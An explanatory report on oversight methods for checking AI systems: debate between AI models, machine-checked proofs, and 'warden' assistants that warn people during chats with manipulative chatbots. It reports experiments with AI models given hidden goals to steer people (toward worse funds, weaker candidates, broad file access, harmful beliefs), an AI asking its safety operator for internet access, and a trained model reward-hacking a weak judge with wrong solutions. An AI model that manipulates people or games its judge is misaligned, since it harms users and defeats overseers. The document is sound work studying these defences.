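Developers could also adapt CriticGPT's training to omissions. Contractors would remove an important fact from a complete file and record what they removed, and the critic would be rewarded for identifying the gap. The critic might learn what a given type of report normally contains and flag reports that lack something. It would then catch a lease that leaves out a standard clause on repairs, but it would miss a prosecutor's omission of tests that failed to match if no prosecutor ever reports them.

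## Opposing assistants and machine-checkable proofs

An opponent who knows about the prosecutor's other nineteen forensic tests can tell the judge, who can then ask to see them. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, and each tries to win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. A listener could also judge a debate herself to check a claim she couldn't assess alone, without trusting either side.

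The two systems state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks the winner. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the question is where the judge should go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have changed her mind after every statement, so she should decide only when neither system has anything to add. The method rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth the best way to win. Irving and colleagues consider whether that claim is true an empirical question.

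### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose a landlord bills a tenant $2,300 for repairs and says this is the total of eight invoices. The invoices are for $310, $120, $450, $80, $200, $640, $90 and $110, which add up to $2,000. The landlord's assistant defends the bill and the tenant's assistant disputes it. In each round, the landlord's assistant splits the disputed amount in two, and the tenant's assistant picks the part it considers wrong.

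| Round | Landlord's assistant claims | True amounts | Tenant's assistant disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoices 1–4: $960; invoices 5–8: $1,340 | $960; $1,040 | Invoices 5–8 |
| 2 | Invoices 5–6: $1,140; invoices 7–8: $200 | $840; $200 | Invoices 5–6 |
| 3 | Invoice 5: $200; invoice 6: $940 | $200; $640 | Invoice 6 |

The tenant checks that each pair of amounts adds up to the amount it came from. Then she looks at invoice 6, sees $640, and rules against the landlord. She has done three additions and read one invoice. Doubling the number of invoices adds only one round, so for a bill based on a million invoices she would do 20 additions and still read only one invoice.

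The landlord's assistant can't avoid this by hiding the error somewhere else, because two parts that add up to a false total can't both be right. If the bill had been correct, the tenant's assistant couldn't have won, since every part it disputed would have led to a matching invoice. The tenant doesn't need to trust either assistant, but she needs to see a genuine invoice at the end. As Irving and colleagues point out, debate works only if the evidence the debaters reveal cannot itself be a lie.

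"AI Safety via Debate" proves a much more general result using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. It models the judge as a program whose number of steps is *polynomial*, growing no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. On its own, this judge can only answer questions that are quick to solve. If one AI system gives it a solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check. With a debate of polynomial length and perfect play on both sides, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. One example is working out which player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns, which would probably take far too long to calculate directly.

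The judge also needs to read very little of the debate, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show. In one of their procedures, one side writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. If the calculation has *s* elementary logical steps, the judge reads at most

log₂ *s* + 3

bits: the position of the disputed step, its result and its two inputs. For a calculation of a million steps, this is 23 bits.

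These theorems assume a judge who never makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person makes a mistake carrying it out. If the tenant had a 2 percent chance of getting each of her 21 checks in the million-invoice dispute wrong, she would make at least one mistake in about 35 percent of such disputes.

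### Flaws that neither side can find

The tenant's assistant won because it could add up the invoices and so always knew which part was wrong. The theorem about PSPACE likewise assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how, without such power, a dishonest debater can present an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument of many steps whose error neither side can locate.

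Suppose, for example, that a number is the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Both debaters therefore know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which.

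The honest debater can only guess which range contains a factor. If it guesses wrong, the debate moves to a range that contains none, and the dishonest debater wins. With six rounds of ten ranges each, the honest debater would guess right every time in only one debate in a million.

The judge can't reject every argument in which one side suspects a flaw but can't find it, because an honest argument may be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can raise the same suspicion about it. Checking individual steps will seldom help her tell the two apart, since almost every step in the dishonest argument is correct too.

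Barnes and Christiano don't think factoring itself would cause trouble, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find. They were more worried by debates between people about physics problems, such as one about icebergs. They thought they could construct a false argument that looked like an honest one for every question they had been studying. The dishonest debater supports the false answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made several false assumptions that make the answer easy to support.

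Honest arguments about these problems were long too. In one example, less than half of the argument contained about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to rule for the honest side. The evidence is fairly informal, since Barnes and Christiano had not tested systematically whether other experts could find the flaws. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it.

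One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument, so that the honest side can check all of it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which an honest side can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. Writing everything out loses much of the advantage of debate, because the debaters can no longer skip the parts that nobody disputes.

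### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the narrowing but divide the work differently. A *prover* states an answer, and an *estimator* gives a probability for it. The debate then goes as follows:

1. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover chooses which subclaim to examine next, and predicts whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
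4. The two repeat these steps with that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can decide.

In the earlier version, the opponent chose what to examine next, so it had to know where the flaw was. Now the estimator only has to express a reasonable amount of doubt. The prover gains points when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error and loses points when it doesn't, with larger gains and losses for larger errors. In the final round, the judge's decision shows how far off the estimator was. In earlier rounds, the prover can score if the estimator's probability for a claim doesn't fit the probabilities it then gives for the subclaims. The prover also starts with some points if the estimator agrees with its answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

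In the factoring example, one of the ten ranges contains a factor, so the estimator gives each "no factor here" claim a probability of 90 percent. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and predicts that 90 percent is too low. Nine times out of ten, the range has no factor and the prover gains 0.1 points. One time in ten, the range has a factor and the prover loses 0.9 points. The average gain is zero, and it is also zero if the prover predicts that 90 percent is too high. To do better, the prover would need information about where the factor is, which an estimator with slightly more computing power could then take into account.

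Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover comes out ahead against any estimator if it can answer its own subclaims and its argument meets a condition called stability. They also prove that for every dishonest prover there is an estimator that beats it on average without needing vastly more computing power, even if the prover's subclaims are obfuscated. However, the estimator's work grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round. It contains a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

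*Stability* means that small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, because about a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. But if an argument has 100 steps and needs every one of them, ρ is 100, and a 1 percent chance of error in each step can be enough to undermine the conclusion.

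Without stability, a dishonest estimator could defeat a true argument by doubting each step so slightly that the prover gains almost nothing by exposing the error. Only the honest prover's guarantee depends on stability. If an argument is unstable, the procedure rejects it whether it is true or false. This would protect a listener from false claims, but honest senders could not prove some true claims to her this way.

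The guarantees also hold only on average. Training AI systems through many such debates can reward correct answers overall, but a tenant who watches a single debate about a lease can still get the wrong verdict. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier error in how the main theorem defined stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave tests with language models to future research.

### Experiments with human judges

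Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign, and half of these answers are wrong. The judge is in roughly the same position as a listener who hears only from the sender. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in an earlier study, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made their judgements less accurate.

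Two studies suggest that debate helps a judge more when the debaters have information the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, and debate helped. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) also tested judges who could see everything the debaters could, and those judges did not consistently do better with a debate than on their own. An opposing assistant may therefore help a tenant much more if it can see the landlord's repair records than if it can see only the lease, which the tenant already has.

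Later studies looked at people who already had an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judged several factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The AI advisers had access to reference sources, and the judges could ask them questions over three rounds.

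Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each of the 507 people in their experiments judged only one case. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers made sure that about half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. They also tried several weaker AI models as judges, including Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements before and after each procedure.

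| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Single adviser: before | Single adviser: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: everyone | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Rahman and colleagues: mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues: sceptics | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Carro and colleagues: people | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Carro and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 84.4 | 76.6 |

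Debate helped people in both studies, but a single adviser did not help overall. The single adviser did the most harm to people who had started with the correct answer. When it wrongly contradicted mainstream judges in this group, about 60 percent of them switched to the wrong answer. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was not statistically significant for the sceptics.

The gains are still modest. Carro and colleagues report that judges were right 57.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so a person who relies on one debate has a large chance of being wrong. When they asked other participants after the debate about a different fact on the same topic, 58.4 percent were right, which was not significantly better than guessing.

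When Carro and colleagues had groups of judges vote and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Confidence was also informative for individuals. Judges who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgements were that confident.

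Without an opponent, true claims don't seem to have much of an advantage over false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure. False claims did worse only when people were already confident of the truth. If debate favours the truth, it is probably because the opponent exposes specific errors, and the judge has to recognise that they have been exposed. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative presentation moved people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even a correct verdict does not limit what else the true statements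 made during the debate convey.

### Experiments with AI judges

A listener might want an AI model to judge the debate for her, but AI judges have had mixed results. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fall in the table narrowly missed statistical significance.

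Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give a plausible explanation for mixed results like these in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution, a copy of that model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For three pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only from the proposer. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions.

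Debate made no difference for the other two pairs. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. These may be the reasons debate didn't help, but five pairs are too few to be sure. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument added nothing to the critic's first statement. If that holds more widely, a tenant with one good critic may already have most of the benefit of a full debate.

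Debate may be more valuable for training models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind model learned to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. When the judge worked alone, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was also slightly higher, at 74.7 percent compared with 72.6 percent without the critic. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 percent.

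The critics in this experiment had a strict word limit because, in early trials without one, they wrote longer and longer critiques. They won almost every debate in those trials, even though many of the solutions were right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such limits can also stop a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. A tenant who lets two assistants argue at any length might reward the one that writes more.

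### Proofs that a computer can check

A listener can check some claims without an opponent or a judge. A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, whether or not the prover is honest and however long or confusing the proof is. An obfuscated argument would fail because the program checks every step and doesn't have to guess which one is wrong.

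Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written mostly by AI, has about 13 million lines of Lean code. Nobody could check that by reading it. But a reader who trusts the checking program needs to read only the statement of the theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2, and the definitions it uses. The gap between the sender's work and the reader's is much larger than any that debate experiments have bridged.

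The same method can prove that software has a particular property. For decades this took so much expert labour that few projects attempted it. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), proving that a C compiler works correctly took about three person-years. A proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

AI could make such proofs much easier to produce, as its share of the work on Fermat's Last Theorem suggests. Suppose an AI system proved that programs built from a certain software library (code that other programs use) can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

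A company that used the library wouldn't have to trust the AI system, but it would have to read what the proof establishes. The proof wouldn't guarantee that the programs give the right output or are safe with larger inputs. A sender who wanted to mislead the company could advertise the library as "mathematically proven secure" and let it assume that the proof covers the case it cares about. An assistant could help by explaining the formal statement in plain language, but the company would then have to trust that explanation.

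The tenant could use a proof for only a small part of her problem. A computer can verify that eight invoices add up to $2,000. It could also prove that no combination of clauses makes her pay for structural repairs, if someone translated the lease into formal logic. But the translation might be wrong, and the proof would not show whether the roof leaks, whether the landlord had the repairs done, or how a court would read an ambiguous clause. Most disclosures depend on facts and judgements like these, which nobody knows how to state formally.

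Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in their work on prover-estimator debate that debate and formal proofs could complement each other. Debaters would supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims, where a single step can decide the result, and debate the less precise ones. In a dispute about a repair bill, the landlord's assistant would prove the total, and the two assistants would argue about whether the roof needed replacing. The tenant would still have to judge that argument herself, and neither assistant could settle it if the only evidence about the roof was the landlord's word.

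## Warnings during a conversation and how people respond to them

When a tenant asks a landlord's chatbot about a lease, the chatbot can adapt its replies to what she says. If she is worried about repairs, it can play down the worry, and if she hesitates, it can mention another applicant. A critic that reads only the lease would miss this, and a debate afterwards would come too late if she has already signed. An assistant working for the tenant could follow the conversation and warn her privately as it happens.

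Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, call such an assistant a *warden*. It is a second language model that reads everything the person and the AI write to each other, but not the AI's private reasoning. After each message from the AI, the warden either sends the person a note that the AI can't see or stays silent. It is instructed to warn about tactics such as false urgency and guilt, about suspicious claims, and about pressure that grows when the person resists. It is also instructed to stay silent if a request is routine, the person is coping well, or the concern is only speculative. Each note rates the risk as medium or high, explains it in two or three sentences and suggests one thing to do.

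The warden can't block or rewrite messages. Wachowiak and colleagues chose this design to leave the decision with the user, and they think it suits subtle manipulation. Such manipulation is often hard to tell apart from good advice, so a blocking filter would remove some useful messages, and the user couldn't judge whether it was right to remove them. When the warden sends her a private note instead, she still sees the original message and can overrule the warden, though she can also ignore a correct warning.

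### Four decisions with and without a warden

Wachowiak and colleagues had 120 people make four decisions, each after a conversation with an AI. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the conversations, chosen at random, and helped honestly in the other two. Some participants had a warden throughout and others had none. The manipulator was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

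| Decision | The manipulator's goal | Fall in its success rate with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two candidates to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 points |
| Which files a coding agent may use to build a website | Access to the user's whole home directory | 39 points |
| Which strategy to present to a board | A bold strategy that would probably pay less | 38 points |
| Which of three funds to invest in | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points |

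Participants made the choice the manipulator wanted 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. Some people would have made these choices without the manipulator, so 65.4 percent overstates the manipulator's effect, but that doesn't undermine the comparison between the two groups.

In the hiring decision, the fall was not statistically significant. The warden may have been less useful there because arguing for a weaker candidate looks a lot like ordinary deliberation.

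The warden also made decisions worse when the AI was honest: participants with a warden chose correctly 8.6 percentage points less often than those without one. In the hiring conversations, the warden often misidentified a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment conversations, it treated honest advice to maximise expected returns as possible manipulation, which reinforced some participants' existing inclination to avoid the worst case.

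The other two decisions make the 8.6 points look a little less serious. The warden objected when an honest coding agent asked to read the website's own folder, but users typically offered individual files instead, so the work could still go ahead. In the board decision, people with a warden chose the better strategy more often even when the AI was honest.

### Weak wardens against stronger manipulators

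Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations, with an AI model playing the person, to compare many kinds of warden. These covered 14 scenarios, including a vote, a hospital triage decision and an AI asking its safety operator for internet access. The warden cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 percent, but also cut the success rate of honest AIs by 14.8 percentage points.

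In each simulation that tested the warden's ability, the manipulator was the strongest of three models from one family and its target was the weakest. The manipulator succeeded 13.5 percent of the time when the warden was as weak as the target, 12.8 percent when the warden was mid-sized, and 10.8 percent when the warden was as strong as the manipulator. The weakest wardens provided almost nine-tenths of the protection that the strongest did.

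This is good news for a tenant whose free assistant is much less capable than the landlord's software. Guilt and false urgency are probably easier to recognise than to use well, and a warden can watch for them without also having to make the decision. However, the manipulators in these tests included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the leading models of late 2026 are stronger. A better manipulator might carefully select true facts instead, and a weak warden would find that much harder to recognise than pressure.

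Manipulators' success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden could explain its warning than when it could only flag a risk. But the simulated targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so these results are more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting how well they would protect people.

### How common manipulation has to be

Whether a warden helps on balance depends on how many conversations are hostile. In the study with people, it prevented 35.0 bad decisions per 100 hostile conversations and spoiled 8.6 good ones per 100 honest conversations. Suppose someone has 1,000 conversations, of which 200 are hostile. The warden would prevent 70 bad decisions and spoil about 69 good ones, so if both kinds of mistake cost the same, it would make almost no difference overall. The exact break-even point is

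8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0) = 19.7 percent.

If fewer than about 20 percent of conversations are hostile, the warden does more harm than good at equal stakes. Stakes are often unequal, though. Let *r* be the cost of a decision that a manipulator wins, divided by the cost of a good decision that the warden spoils. The break-even share is then

8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0 × *r*).

The table also shows the result of the same calculation with the simulation's figures, a benefit of 22.3 points and a loss of 14.8.

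| Cost of a manipulated decision compared with a spoiled one | Break-even share, people | Break-even share, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| One-third as much | 42% | 67% |
| The same | 20% | 40% |
| Three times as much | 8% | 18% |
| Ten times as much | 2% | 6% |

Giving a hostile agent access to every file on a computer could easily be ten times as bad as limiting an honest one to a few selected files. A warden for that decision would be worthwhile even if only one agent in 40 were hostile. But if a false alarm might make someone refuse an urgent medical treatment, while the manipulation would just sell them an unnecessary subscription, a warden would be worthwhile only if manipulation were very common.

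These break-even points are rough because the loss of 8.6 points comes from only 240 conversations with honest AIs, so the true loss could easily be several points higher or lower. At equal stakes, the break-even share would be 8 percent if the loss were 3 points and 30 percent if it were 15 points. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend reading warnings. A warden that warned less readily would change both the benefit and the loss, since wardens have the same trade-off between precision and recall as critics.

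Most conversations with AI systems are probably not hostile, so it may make sense to turn a warden on only for some of them. A tenant could use it when she talks to her landlord's chatbot, because the landlord has an obvious reason to steer her, and leave it off when she asks another chatbot for a recipe.

### Immediate warnings and written replies

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested when an assistant should warn people and how much effort it should demand from them. They had 150 people plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten points, the chatbot followed a hidden instruction to use a *dark pattern*, a tactic that steers people, possibly against their interests. For example, it might flatter the user before making a suggestion, or describe one hotel warmly and another in a single flat sentence.

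The assistant was an animated dog next to the chat. When a separate model detected a dark pattern, the dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the user to reconsider the exchange, without recommending a choice. The researchers compared five groups of 30 people:

| Group | Steered suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
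| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% |
| Immediate warning that the user could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Immediate warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Poonsiriwong and colleagues predicted that immediate warnings with a written reply would work best, because earlier research had found that making people stop and think reduces their reliance on AI advice. But only the immediate warning that users could dismiss did significantly better than no assistant. They suggest that writing a reply might use up attention that people need for judging the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention. The difference between the two kinds of immediate warning could also be due to chance, so the written reply may have added nothing.

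Participants could click a flag on any message that seemed manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged any message with a planned tactic. People who received the successful warnings flagged hardly more of these messages than people without an assistant (4.3 percent compared with 3.7 percent), and were no more aware of manipulation when asked afterwards. Anyone who measured only whether people noticed the manipulation would have concluded that the warnings failed.

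Noticing a tactic didn't reliably help people resist it. They most often flagged messages in which the chatbot claimed human experiences, such as remembering the smell of bread, but still followed 73.3 percent of the suggestions in those messages.

Following a steered suggestion is not always a mistake, since a chatbot can flatter someone and then suggest a good museum. The choice of hotel is better evidence that the warnings improved decisions, because the favoured hotel cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the people without an assistant chose the favoured hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who could dismiss the warnings.

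The table covers only steered suggestions, so we can't tell from it whether the dog also put people off good ones. For the group that could dismiss the warnings, the published error rates imply that the dog barked about 13 times in 28 replies, including about four times at replies with no planned tactic. People might tire of that quickly in daily use, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that repeated security warnings lose their effect.

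### Showing people the tactics

A much larger experiment gave people more detail about how a chatbot was influencing them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a personal topic, such as managing money. The chatbot secretly tried to move all of them towards a harmful belief. About half used an interface called DISARM.

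After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM showed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden motive it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation. An earlier version kept a detailed panel always on screen, but the 12 people who tried it rarely used the panel, and some found it overwhelming.

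Participants rated how true the belief was from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, while those with it moved 3.3 points, 78 percent less. Participants with DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 among those without it. Their intention to follow its advice was also lower, but by a smaller margin.

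Many people carried on as normal after the warnings. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages that DISARM users wrote and found no resistance in 40.5 percent of them. Users disputed the substance of the advice in 28.4 percent and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6 percent. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal. But people who were harder to persuade may also have been more likely to argue, so this doesn't prove that resisting protected people.

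DISARM took its tags from the manipulative chatbot's plan, which listed the tactic and motive for each reply before the chatbot wrote it. A real listener's assistant would not have that plan, so the experiment shows how people respond to nearly perfect detection. Smith and colleagues had first tried a separate model that saw only the conversation, but its labels barely agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment also had no group with an honest chatbot, so it gives no figure for false alarms or break-even point.

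Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together. The notice alone might have produced much of the effect, since it told users directly that the chatbot could be manipulative. Smith and colleagues also worry about a "protective honeypot", their term for an interface whose warnings make people feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulator. In some cases, helping the user leave would be better.

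Help can also come after the conversation if the listener hasn't acted yet, but it would do little for a tenant who had already signed a lease. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that a later correction reversed the effect of an AI that had argued for a conspiracy theory.

### When the assistant is wrong

Participants in the warden study rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, although it sometimes led them away from good decisions. Fact-checking experiments show more clearly what people do when an assistant is wrong, because the researchers can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

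In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten passages from Wikipedia or an explanation from ChatGPT, which judged 78 percent of the claims correctly. The table shows how often the participants were right.

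| Help | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Across all claims, ChatGPT's explanations appeared to help people as much as passages did, and people took one minute per claim with explanations instead of two and a half with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did much worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on its wrong explanations as on its right ones, which suggests they didn't notice the difference.

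Explanations did 8 points better than the passages when they were right and 19 points worse when they were wrong. An assistant would therefore have to be right more than 19/27, or about 70 percent, of the time for its explanations to do better than the passages overall. If people responded the same way to a model that was right 95 percent of the time, its explanations would do almost 7 points better overall, but people would still accept about two-thirds of its mistakes.

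Some participants saw two explanations from ChatGPT, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false. Seeing both made them less likely to accept a wrong answer, but overall they were no more accurate than participants who had the passages.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that both wrong and uncertain answers from ChatGPT did harm. The study showed 2,159 participants 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but of the 20 true ones it called four false and was unsure about 13. Its fact-checks did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by people did.

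When ChatGPT wrongly labeled a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by 12.75 percentage points. When it gave an unsure verdict on a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points, perhaps because people took "unsure" to mean "possibly true". The second result comes from only two headlines, so it might not hold for others.

Newer assistants have done better. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 people rated their trust in political headlines before and after questioning a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Correct answers raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the user's. Much of the improvement is probably because this chatbot could search the web, while the one in the earlier experiment often replied that it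 had no information. Better models make fewer mistakes, but this chatbot's wrong and inconclusive answers still changed people's trust.

Two other recent studies had similar findings. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Those who saw an AI explanation decided quickly but relied on it too much and were less accurate, especially when the answer was long. Those who saw relevant passages were about as accurate as people with the whole document, and faster. In *Feeling the Facts* (2026), Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues found that a wearable device that checks facts during a conversation made people better at spotting false information. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that the device's errors also steered users away from accurate content.

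### Detection and response

An assistant's protection depends on how often it warns correctly and on what people do with its warnings. Suppose it warns in a share *d* of hostile conversations and a share *f* of honest ones. A correct warning prevents a bad decision with probability *c*, and a false one spoils a good decision with probability *w*. If both mistakes cost the same, the break-even share of hostile conversations is

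*f* × *w* / (*d* × *c* + *f* × *w*).

Take an assistant that warns in 80 percent of hostile conversations and 20 percent of honest ones:

| How people respond | Correct warnings that work (*c*) | False warnings that do harm (*w*) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They follow most warnings | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| They follow half of them | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| They reject most false ones | 50% | 10% | 5% |

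If people follow all warnings more often, the benefit and the harm increase in the same proportion, so the break-even share stays at 20 percent. The share falls only if people follow correct warnings more often than false ones. A developer who can't improve detection could therefore still make the assistant more useful by making its warnings easier to check.

Some warnings are much easier to check than others. When the warden warned that an agent was requesting access to the user's whole home directory, the user could confirm this by looking at the request. The user had no particular fact to look up when the warden warned that an honest adviser was subtly steering someone away from a strategy. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the explanation took less effort than doing the task.

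The people who most need to check the evidence may not look at it, even when it is available. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted an AI fact-checker more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the evidence. To avoid this, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes collecting the person's judgement and the AI's separately and then combining them, so that neither influences the other. This could work for a yes-or-no verdict on a headline, but it is harder to apply to a conversation in which the person must keep deciding how to reply.

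People also draw conclusions when an assistant stays silent. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites an experiment in which labelling some false headlines made people think the unlabelled ones were more accurate. An assistant's silence could have the same effect on the tenant. If 20 percent of the chatbots she talks to are hostile and her assistant has the detection rates above, about 6 percent of her conversations without a warning will still be with hostile chatbots. If she treats silence as a guarantee and stops looking for problems herself, the manipulators her assistant misses will persuade her more easily than if she had no assistant.

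## How senders respond to machine readers

Suppose a developer tests a lease assistant on 1,000 existing leases and finds that it catches 90 percent of harmful clauses. The landlords who wrote those leases didn't know about the assistant. Once many tenants use it, a landlord can run his own drafts through it and reword a harmful clause until the warning disappears. If each new wording has an independent 10 percent chance of getting past the assistant, a landlord who tries 20 wordings has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that does. The assistant hasn't changed, but the 90 percent figure no longer describes the leases that tenants receive.

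Senders can also respond in ways that help the listener. A landlord with a good lease has more reason to spell out its terms if he expects someone to read them.

### Company filings written for machines

The best evidence of both kinds of response comes from American companies, whose reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had many machine readers long before ChatGPT.

Blankespoor's *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (2019) tested whether companies disclose more when their reports become easier to use. A company benefits from adding detail only if investors, analysts or regulators take it in, and risks a penalty for omitting it only if they notice. Footnotes to financial statements are valuable but laborious to read because they mix text and numbers in many formats, so companies may have had little reason to put much in them.

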